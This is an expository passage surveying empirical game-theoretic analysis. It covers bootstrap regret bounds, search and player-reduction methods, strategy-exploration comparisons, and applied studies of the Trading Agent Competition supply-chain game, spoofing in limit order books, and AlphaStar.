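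The estimated game has a mixed equilibrium in which each bidder uses 0.3 with probability 0.35. By these payoffs, both bidders using 0.3 is also an equilibrium, as is both using 0.7, although Wellman and colleagues call the mixed equilibrium the only symmetric one. To judge how reliable the mixed equilibrium is, they used the bootstrap, a statistical method that treats the recorded data as a stand-in for the process that produced them. For each entry in the table, they drew 20 payoffs at random from the 20 recorded, allowing repeats, and averaged them. They then calculated the regret of the original equilibrium in the new table.

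Across 50 such tables, the median regret was 0.16, and the 95% upper limit was 0.72. The true regret is 0.01. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.72 with Bennett's inequality, the analyst would need well over a thousand runs per profile.

The bootstrap needs far less data, but no proof shows that its limits are reliable in empirical games, so Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman (2014) tested it in *Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games*. For each setting, they generated 1,000 games with known payoffs, added noise, solved the resulting empirical games, and checked how often the true regret fell below the bootstrap's 95% limit. With a reliable method, this would happen 95% of the time. In the tabulated results, which include games built from a credit-network simulator, the rate ranged from 92.4% to 99.7%.

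A limit on regret can be reliable but still high. In one set of random games with payoffs from 0 to 100 and heavy noise, the 95% limit on regret for pure-strategy equilibria was 71.6 with 10 runs per profile and 13.5 with 100. Reporting those equilibria without the limits would have badly misled readers.

The bootstrap did less well on the credit-network data, where its limits at other confidence levels were less accurate and improved less with more data. Wiedenbeck and colleagues had only one such game, and its "true" payoffs were averages of simulation runs, so they couldn't tell whether the method or the test caused the weaker results. This uncertainty matters because the credit network was the only case that came from a real simulator.

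They also used the bootstrap to decide when to stop sampling. The rule stops once the 95% limit for some equilibrium falls to a chosen tolerance, here 0.5. In the noisiest random games, it used an average of 94 runs per profile and returned equilibria with a mean regret of 0.93. Stopping when the set of equilibria no longer changed took 79 runs but gave a mean regret of 2.64. A rule that required precise payoff estimates reached the cap of 1,000 runs and gave a mean regret of 0.52. The bootstrap rule struck a good balance between regret and sampling, though its mean regret exceeded the 0.5 tolerance. In several settings where sampling usually stopped after the first five runs, the 95% limits held only about 90% of the time.

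### Tests of search and player reduction

In any two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1, a search can provably find strategies with regret of at most 0.5 without a complete payoff table. The search starts with any strategy for the first player, finds the second player's best response to it, and then finds the first player's best response to that. The second player uses their best response, while the first plays the original strategy or the new one with equal probability. Each player is then best-responding at least half of the time and can lose at most 1 otherwise, so neither player's regret exceeds that bound.

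Fearnley and colleagues showed that in a two-player game with 100 strategies each, evaluating 199 of the 10,000 profiles is enough to find an approximate equilibrium with regret of at most half the payoff range. That much regret is rarely acceptable, and finding an exact equilibrium can require evaluating every profile. Wellman and colleagues, who describe this result, expect practical search methods to need fewer profiles than the worst case by exploiting whatever structure a game has.

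Jordan and colleagues tested that expectation for minimum-regret-first search by comparing it with tabu search, which repeatedly moves to a player's best response and keeps a list of profiles it may not revisit. For one set of five-player games with random, unrelated payoffs, they generated 20 games of each size, kept the 12 that had an equilibrium without mixing, and ran each method 100 times per game. The table gives the average share of profiles each method examined before confirming an equilibrium.

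| Games | Profiles | Minimum-regret-first | Tabu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 5 strategies each | 3,125 | 53.4% | 52.3% |
| Random, 10 strategies each | 100,000 | 37.1% | 41.8% |
| Congestion, 4 players | 65,536 | 0.15% | 0.10% |

The difference in the smaller random games could easily be chance. In the larger ones, minimum-regret-first search did better, and it also confirmed good approximate equilibria much earlier. Tabu search did better in the congestion games, where players choose among facilities whose value depends on how many others choose them. A sequence of best responses always leads to an equilibrium in such games, which suits tabu search well. Even so, the gap was only roughly 98 profiles against 66, and the structure of the game made far more difference than the choice of method.

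These tests assumed exact payoffs. Jordan and colleagues also added artificial noise to a 35-profile game based on a supply-chain tournament. They proposed a method that samples the profile expected to reveal the most about which profile has the lowest regret, and it beat an earlier sampling method at both noise levels. Minimum-regret-first search with a fixed 30 samples per profile did worse than the new method when noise was low, but about as well when noise was high.

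For deviation-preserving player reduction, Wiedenbeck and Wellman proved that everyone playing the same unmixed strategy is an equilibrium of the reduced game if and only if it is an equilibrium of the full game. This holds because the reduced game takes the payoffs for that profile, and for every deviation by one player, directly from the matching profiles of the full game. There is no such guarantee for mixed equilibria, and in the worst case the approximation can be arbitrarily bad.

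They tested mixed equilibria in games with 12 agents and six strategies, which are small enough to solve in full. The games included 250 congestion games, 250 versions of a credit-network game made by recombining simulation data, and 250 "local-effect" games, in which a strategy's payoff depends on how many agents choose it or related strategies. Deviation-preserving reduction to four players needs 336 of the full game's 6,188 profiles, while hierarchical reduction to six players needs 462. The table shows the average distance between the equilibrium mixes of the reduced and full games, where 0 means they are identical and the maximum is about 1.4.

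| Games | Hierarchical, six players | Deviation-preserving, four players |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion | 0.099 | 0.022 |
| Local-effect | 0.088 | 0.037 |
| Credit network | 0.467 | 0.640 |

The method that used fewer profiles was closer in two of the three classes. The credit-network result is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because a game can have several equilibria and a reduced game may lead to a different but equally good one. Measuring regret in the full game avoids that problem. On that measure, deviation-preserving reduction did better in every class than the nearest hierarchical reduction that used at least as many profiles, although the comparison of four players with six wasn't statistically significant for congestion games or credit networks. With three players, it also did better than "twins" reduction, an older method limited to two players, but not significantly in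 the credit network.

Games with 12 agents are much smaller than those analysts most want to reduce, but some evidence comes from larger games. Wellman and colleagues report that Brinkman reduced financial markets of up to 216 agents to four or six players and confirmed by further sampling that the added regret was small compared with the markets' natural variability.

### Comparing ways of adding strategies

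In the four-strategy game, the solution's regret was 3, 4, 5 and then 0 as strategies were added in order. Regret can rise even though each strategy set contains the one before it, because the equilibrium of a restricted game needn't be the profile with the lowest regret. With strategies 1 and 2, the equilibrium is for both players to use strategy 2, which has a regret of 4, although both using strategy 1 has a regret of only 3. The lowest regret available was 3, 3, 3 and then 0, so by that measure the empirical game never got worse.

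Wang, Ma and Wellman (2022), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, recommend judging a set of strategies by this lowest regret, which can never rise as strategies are added. It is usually too expensive to calculate, so researchers pick a profile with some solver and report its regret instead. Much earlier work, including the 2017 paper that introduced PSRO, measured each method with its own solver. Wang and colleagues showed how badly that can mislead, using a small zero-sum game. These are the first player's payoffs:

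| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| **B** | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| **C** | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Both the double oracle method and fictitious play start with A and add C, the best response to it. The double oracle method then selects the equilibrium of the game limited to A and C, in which both players use C. A player could gain 2 by switching from this to B. Fictitious play selects an equal mix of A and C, from which a player could gain only 1.5. Fictitious play therefore looks better by this measure, even though both methods have found the same strategies.

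In the next round, fictitious play finds C again and adds no new strategy, but its regret still falls to about 1.37 because C now has more weight in the mix. The double oracle method, which had appeared to be behind, adds B and reaches the true equilibrium, where both players use B.

A fair comparison applies the same solver to every method's strategies, and published rankings that don't do this deserve little weight. In Leduc poker, a simplified card game often used in such tests, PSRO with a minimum probability for every strategy seemed to beat the double oracle method by a wide margin when each was measured with its own solver, but the lead was small with a common solver. Wang and colleagues add that the common solver has to be a good one, and that an equal mix isn't, because it gives weight to strategies that are useful only against particular opponents.

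*Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) represents the empirical game as a tree of moves instead of a payoff table. The tree makes it possible to require a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which is stricter than a Nash equilibrium. Players must also act sensibly at points the game would never reach if everyone followed the equilibrium, given reasonable beliefs about what they can't see.

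They proved that their algorithm converges to such an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. They tested it on other two-player games instead of proving convergence. In about 2,000 empirical games with payoffs of around 10, the largest gain available at any single decision point averaged about 0.01 or less.

They then used these equilibria as PSRO's training targets. In a variant of the card game Goofspiel, this mostly lowered regret faster than using ordinary Nash equilibria, though the averages cover only five trials. In 25 trials on a bargaining game, neither was clearly better. Konicki and colleagues suggest this is because players in the bargaining game often reveal their private information early, so beliefs matter in few situations.

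Nguyen and Wellman (2026) removed the simulator in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method takes a fixed set of recorded games and trains several neural networks to predict what would happen in other games. Where the networks disagree, the data probably contain little relevant information, so the method penalizes strategies that lead to those situations. It also favours strategies whose possible deviations the data cover well, and picks training targets by their worst plausible regret.

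They tested it on a two-player bargaining game, using records of either random play or a mix of equilibrium strategies. One comparison method trains on the predictions without this caution, and another also blends its solution with an imitation of the recorded play. The table shows the average true regret over ten trials, with the same solver used to compute every method's final profile.

| Recorded games | Cautious method | No caution | With imitation |
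|---|---|---|---|
| 500, random play | 4.23 | 5.09 | 3.85 |
| 1,000, random play | 2.40 | 3.74 | 2.96 |
| 2,000, random play | 1.66 | 3.28 | 2.83 |
| 500, equilibrium play | 2.02 | 2.38 | 2.82 |
| 1,000, equilibrium play | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.92 |
| 2,000, equilibrium play | 0.88 | 1.40 | 1.92 |

The cautious method did worse than imitation when it had only 500 random games to learn from, and its lead over the incautious method with 1,000 equilibrium games could be due to chance. In the other tests it generally did better. But Nguyen and Wellman chose its settings by measuring true regret, which requires access to the real game. An analyst with only recorded data couldn't do that, and might get worse results.

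### Where proofs and tests agree and differ

Both proofs and tests show that more simulation makes the answers more accurate, but they give very different estimates of how much is enough. The bootstrap is the sensible choice for most studies, with extra runs when payoffs are very noisy. The formal bounds are worth the extra effort when the analyst needs to find every equilibrium, or when a rare, extreme payoff might be missing from the data.

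Proofs and tests also differ on how to add strategies. If each round adds exact best responses to the lowest-regret profile available, the regret of that profile can never rise from one round to the next. But Wellman and colleagues report that in tests by Wang and colleagues and others, this target didn't always perform as well as targets without that guarantee. In one simple auction, adding some strategies at random made the search faster than always adding the best response to the current equilibrium. No one yet knows which target is best for a given game, so an analyst studying a new game should try several targets and compare them with the same solver.

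## What applied studies have found

### Ruinous buying in a supply-chain tournament

In 2003 the Trading Agent Competition added a game about supply chains. Six programs, each from a different team, play manufacturers of personal computers. Over 220 simulated days they buy components, assemble 16 models and bid for customers' orders. A program's score is its total profit, with no credit for leftover stock.

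The 2003 rules had a flaw. A supplier's price depended on how much of its capacity was still free between the order and the delivery date:

price = base price × (1 − 0.5 × free capacity / total capacity)

On the first day, day 0, all capacity was available, so every component cost half its base price, the lowest it would ever be. Any one manufacturer therefore benefited from ordering most of the year's components that day. But when they all did so, they committed themselves before anyone knew how many computers customers would want. If demand was weak, they had to cut prices to sell their stock.

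More teams ordered heavily on day 0 as the preliminary rounds went on. The Michigan team had designed its program, Deep Maize, to follow demand through the year, which is little use if every team buys all its components on the first day. For the second semifinal, the team tried a blocking tactic. Deep Maize asked each supplier for 85,000 units of each component that supplier made, or 170 days' worth of capacity. The supplier reserved that capacity while waiting for a reply, so it had little to offer teams whose requests it handled later that day. Deep Maize then took a small part of the order and declined the rest.

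In the heat where Deep Maize did this, the programs made an average profit of $7.02 million. In the other heat, they lost an average of $17.51 million. Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, who give the team's account in *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, caution that the two heats also had different programs and different levels of demand. Over all the semifinal and final games, the gap between games with and without blocking was about $8 million per program and only marginally significant.

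So the analysts turned to simulation, but each game took about an hour on seven processors, one for each manufacturer and one for the market. The results were also noisy, mostly because customer demand varied so much from game to game. However, the game's rules specify how demand evolves, so the analysts could work out its distribution without playing any games. They fitted a straight line to profit as a function of average daily demand, then averaged that line over the known distribution.

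Suppose a sample of games averages 216 customer requests a day, when the long-run average is 196, and the fitted line shows profit rising by $0.2 million for each extra request. The analyst then subtracts 20 × 0.2 = $4 million from the sample's average profit to correct for the unusually high demand. The true relationship may not be a straight line, so the method adds a little bias, but it greatly reduces noise. Wellman and colleagues report that it cut the simulation needed by up to half. In the tournament games, it reduced the apparent benefit of blocking from about $8.0 million to $6.6 million.

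The empirical game had two strategies, both versions of Deep Maize. The aggressive version ordered heavily on day 0, and the baseline version treated day 0 like any other day. Estelle and colleagues ran at least 30 games for each profile, with and without a program that blocked. The table gives the demand-adjusted results.

| | Nobody blocks | One program blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each aggressive buyer on total profit | −$20.9M | Not significant |
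| Probability of aggressive buying in symmetric equilibrium | 0.82 | 0.03 or 0.99 |
| Expected profit per program in that equilibrium | −$9.59M | $5.92M or $7.01M |
| Highest regret of any mix that all players share | $10.6M | $0.97M |

Teams in the tournament bought early and lost money, but the results could not show whether this was a mistake. In the empirical game it was not, because when nobody blocks, no program can do better by holding back alone. Heavy buying is therefore stable even though everyone expects a loss. Blocking makes the choice between buying heavily and holding back nearly irrelevant. When Estelle and colleagues let every player choose whether to block, each blocked with probability 0.58 in the symmetric equilibrium. These results cover only variants of one program, since the game left out the other teams' programs, including the one that won the tournament.

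### Trying out a rule by solving the game it creates

The organisers changed the rules for 2004, in part by making manufacturers pay to store components. They raised this charge fivefold when early buying stayed high in the qualifying round, but this made no visible difference. In games where nobody blocked, day-0 orders were 14% higher than in 2003.

Empirical mechanism design is a way to answer questions such as whether an even higher storage charge would have worked. Each possible rule creates a different game, so the analyst builds and solves an empirical game for each one and compares the equilibria by whatever the designer cares about. If a rule leads to several equilibria, the designer can judge it by the worst one or by an average. Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006), in *Empirical mechanism design*, applied this method to the storage charge and concluded that no reasonable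 setting was likely to have had the desired effect.

*An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition*, a companion paper by the same three researchers (Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman), gives detailed figures. Each of the six players chose a multiple of Deep Maize's usual day-0 order, from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.3, which makes 462 profiles for each level of the charge. The researchers studied five levels, from 0% to 200% a year, and ran 2,670 games over six months, covering only about a tenth of the profiles. They used a directed search to find the stable profiles and, as a cross-check, fitted the missing payoffs with three machine-learning methods.

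All the methods predicted that a higher charge would reduce early buying. If the six multiples add up to 3, the manufacturers have committed a third of the suppliers' capacity for the whole game on the first day. The researchers aimed for a total below 2, though even that was more than they would have liked. At the charge used in the 2004 final, the predictions ran from about 3 to 4.5. A straight-line extrapolation suggested that a charge of 320% would bring the total below 2. But when the researchers simulated that charge, the total was still between 2.7 and 3.3, and the manufacturers almost always lost money.

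The 2004 teams wrote their programs without reference to this study's model, so their behaviour can be used as an independent check on its predictions. The model correctly predicted that heavy buying would survive the new rules, but actual buying was somewhat above the top of the predicted range. One possible reason is that the search counted a profile as stable if no player was known to gain more than $2.5 million by deviating, which is a loose standard when less than $4 million separated the top three finalists.

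In 2005 the organisers made deeper changes to how suppliers behaved, and early buying became much less important. That fits the finding that the storage charge was the wrong thing to adjust, although nobody had used the model to choose the new rules. Researchers later applied the same approach to reserve prices in advertising auctions and to how often a market should match its orders.

### Ranking programs against an equilibrium

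A program's tournament score depends on which opponents it met. To evaluate programs against a standard population of opponents instead, Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2007), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, found an equilibrium of a game among the best programs that teams had released after the tournaments. They then calculated how much a player would lose by switching from the equilibrium to each program.

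The first analysis covered six programs from 2005 and used 2,110 valid games. In the equilibrium, players used PhantAgent with probability 0.40, Mertacor with probability 0.38, and TacTex, the tournament winner, with probability only 0.11. PhantAgent had been eliminated in the semifinals with an average loss of $6.64 million.

They then ranked eleven programs from both years against an equilibrium of 2006 programs, using about 10,000 games. The final scores below are from each program's own year.

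| Program | Loss from switching to it ($M) | Average score in the final ($M) |
|---|---|---|
| TacTex 2006 | 0 | 5.85 |
| PhantAgent 2006 | 0 | 4.15 |
| Deep Maize 2006, semifinal version | 0 | – |
| Mertacor 2005 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Deep Maize 2006, final version | 0.95 | 3.58 |
| Maxon 2006, semifinal version | 1.03 | – |
| MinneTAC 2005 | 1.23 | −0.31 |
| PhantAgent 2005 | 1.51 | – |
| Deep Maize 2005 | 3.18 | −0.22 |
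| MinneTAC 2006 | 3.48 | −2.70 |
| TacTex 2005 | 5.96 | 4.74 |

The first three tie at zero because they make up the equilibrium, and every strategy in an equilibrium mix earns the same payoff. Two of them took the top two places in the 2006 final. The third is the semifinal version of Deep Maize, which the Michigan team revised before the final. The team was surprised to find that, by this measure, the revision had made the program worse. The method also allowed comparisons between programs from different years, which no tournament had staged. Against an equilibrium of 2005 programs, each of the three 2006 leaders would have gained between $4.2 million and $6.6 million.

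TacTex 2005 won its tournament but comes last here, a result that deserves some suspicion. The tournament version learned from one game to the next, while the simulated version started afresh each time and played under 2006 rules. Jordan and colleagues also used hierarchical reduction to turn six players into three, so copies of a program always entered in pairs. Most of these programs did badly alongside copies of themselves, and six copies of TacTex 2005 made one of the least stable profiles. The teams had no reason to prepare for that, since a program never plays against itself in a tournament. Jordan and colleagues expected the reduction to be accurate but had not checked it for this game.

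PhantAgent's results are weak evidence that the ranking can predict later performance. The agent looked much stronger in the 2005 analysis than in the 2005 tournament, and it came second the next year, but its developers had improved it in the meantime.

### Learning to trade

Many financial exchanges use a continuous double auction, in which traders can post offers to buy or sell at any time and a trade happens as soon as two offers match. Researchers had been writing trading strategies for this kind of market for years, and most published comparisons in which their own strategy did well against a few others.

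Schvartzman and Wellman studied the problem in 2009 in a market of 16 traders choosing among 14 strategies. The full game has almost 68 million profiles, so they reduced it to four players, which leaves 2,380. They then added strategies by the double oracle method, using reinforcement learning to find best responses. PSRO, which uses deep networks for the same purpose, came eight years later. Wellman and colleagues report that such methods produced strategies that outperformed hand-written ones across several trading games.

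A strategy that wins in this way has beaten opponents who were themselves playing well, which is harder than beating an arbitrary mixture of strategies. But the test takes place in a simulator, and a trader who wanted to use the strategy on a real exchange would need to know how competitors there behave. They may be far from equilibrium.

### Fake orders in a financial market

Spoofing, which the United States outlawed in 2010, means placing large orders with no intention of trading. A manipulator who wants to sell posts big offers to buy. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their own bids. The manipulator then sells to them at the higher price and cancels the fake orders. Spoofing works only on traders who learn from the order book, the public list of outstanding offers, so its effect depends on how many traders choose to use that information.

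Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) modeled that choice in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*. They simulated a market for one security with either 28 or 65 ordinary traders, each choosing one of eleven strategies. Four strategies use recent orders to estimate how likely an offer at each price is to succeed, and the other seven ignore the order book and ask for a random margin over the trader's own valuation. The simulations covered 36 settings, combining three levels of volatility in the security's value, three levels of noise in traders' information about it, the two market sizes, and the presence or absence of a spoofer. They ran thousands of simulations for each profile they examined, and used deviation-preserving reduction to keep the number of profiles manageable.

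Without a spoofer, some traders read the order book in equilibrium in every setting except two small, volatile markets where traders already had fairly good information of their own. Reading the book usually made prices follow the security's value more closely and raised the traders' total gains.

Wang and colleagues then added a spoofer who kept a fake order for 200 units just below the best genuine bid. They held everyone's strategy fixed and ran 20,000 pairs of simulations that were identical except for the fake orders. Prices rose in every market where some traders read the order book, and rose more with 28 traders than with 65. In a separate test, they measured what a manipulator earned by buying one unit and selling it later, with and without spoofing in between. The table gives averages across settings, in the simulator's units of money.

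| | 28 traders | 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Change in gains of traders who read the book | −184 | −238 |
| Change in gains of traders who ignore it | +19 | +40 |
| Net change, as a share of the largest possible total gains | −0.9% | −0.5% |
| Manipulator's profit without spoofing | 201.8 | 46.3 |
| Manipulator's profit with spoofing | 206.1 | 50.5 |

Spoofing had a small effect on the manipulator's profit, raising it by about 2% in the smaller market and 9% in the larger one. The increases were statistically significant, however, and a real manipulator would trade more than one unit. The losses fell on traders who read the order book, and some of what they lost went to traders who ignored it.

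An ordinary simulation could have produced that table, but it would not have shown whether the victims would stop reading the order book. To find out, Wang and colleagues solved the games again with the spoofer present. Fewer traders read the book, but in most settings some still did because it was still worthwhile. Total gains were usually lower than without spoofing, except in some large markets with very noisy information, where the effect was unclear. In this model, spoofing does not drive away the traders it depends on, so a market that wants to be rid of it has to intervene.

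They then tested one remedy, again by solving the game that each version of the rule creates. The exchange hides the best few prices on each side of the book, so that a spoofer can't see where to place a fake order safely. When it hid one or two price levels, reading the book was still generally worthwhile, and prices were much less distorted. Hiding four could make the book so uninformative that far fewer traders used it. They also tested spoofers who probed the market to find the hidden prices, and found that the effort and risk of probing outweighed the gains.

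The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The simulated spoofer reacts instantly, so nobody can trade against its fake orders, whereas a real spoofer risks having them filled. Wang and colleagues chose settings to cover a range of conditions, not to match a particular exchange, so the 0.9% loss is not an estimate for any real market. They also list sampling error, the player reduction and the limited set of strategies as possible sources of error. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide some support, though from another simulation by an overlapping group of researchers. They tested two new spoofing strategies and found that spoofing was much less profitable, and did less harm to others, in markets with plenty of buyers and sellers.

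### Outside markets

Some of the best-known uses are outside trade. When DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, the developers tracked the equilibrium among the many versions that training had produced. This let them measure progress even though a new version could beat its immediate predecessor and still lose to an older one. The simulator introduces no modeling error in this case because it is the game itself.

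In computer security, Hutchins and colleagues used the method in 2024 to rank strategies for defending a network, and Wellman and colleagues cite a survey of similar work. Such a ranking depends as much on the attacks in the simulator as on the defences. The top-ranked defence may fail against an attack that nobody thought to include, and real attackers have every reason to look for one.
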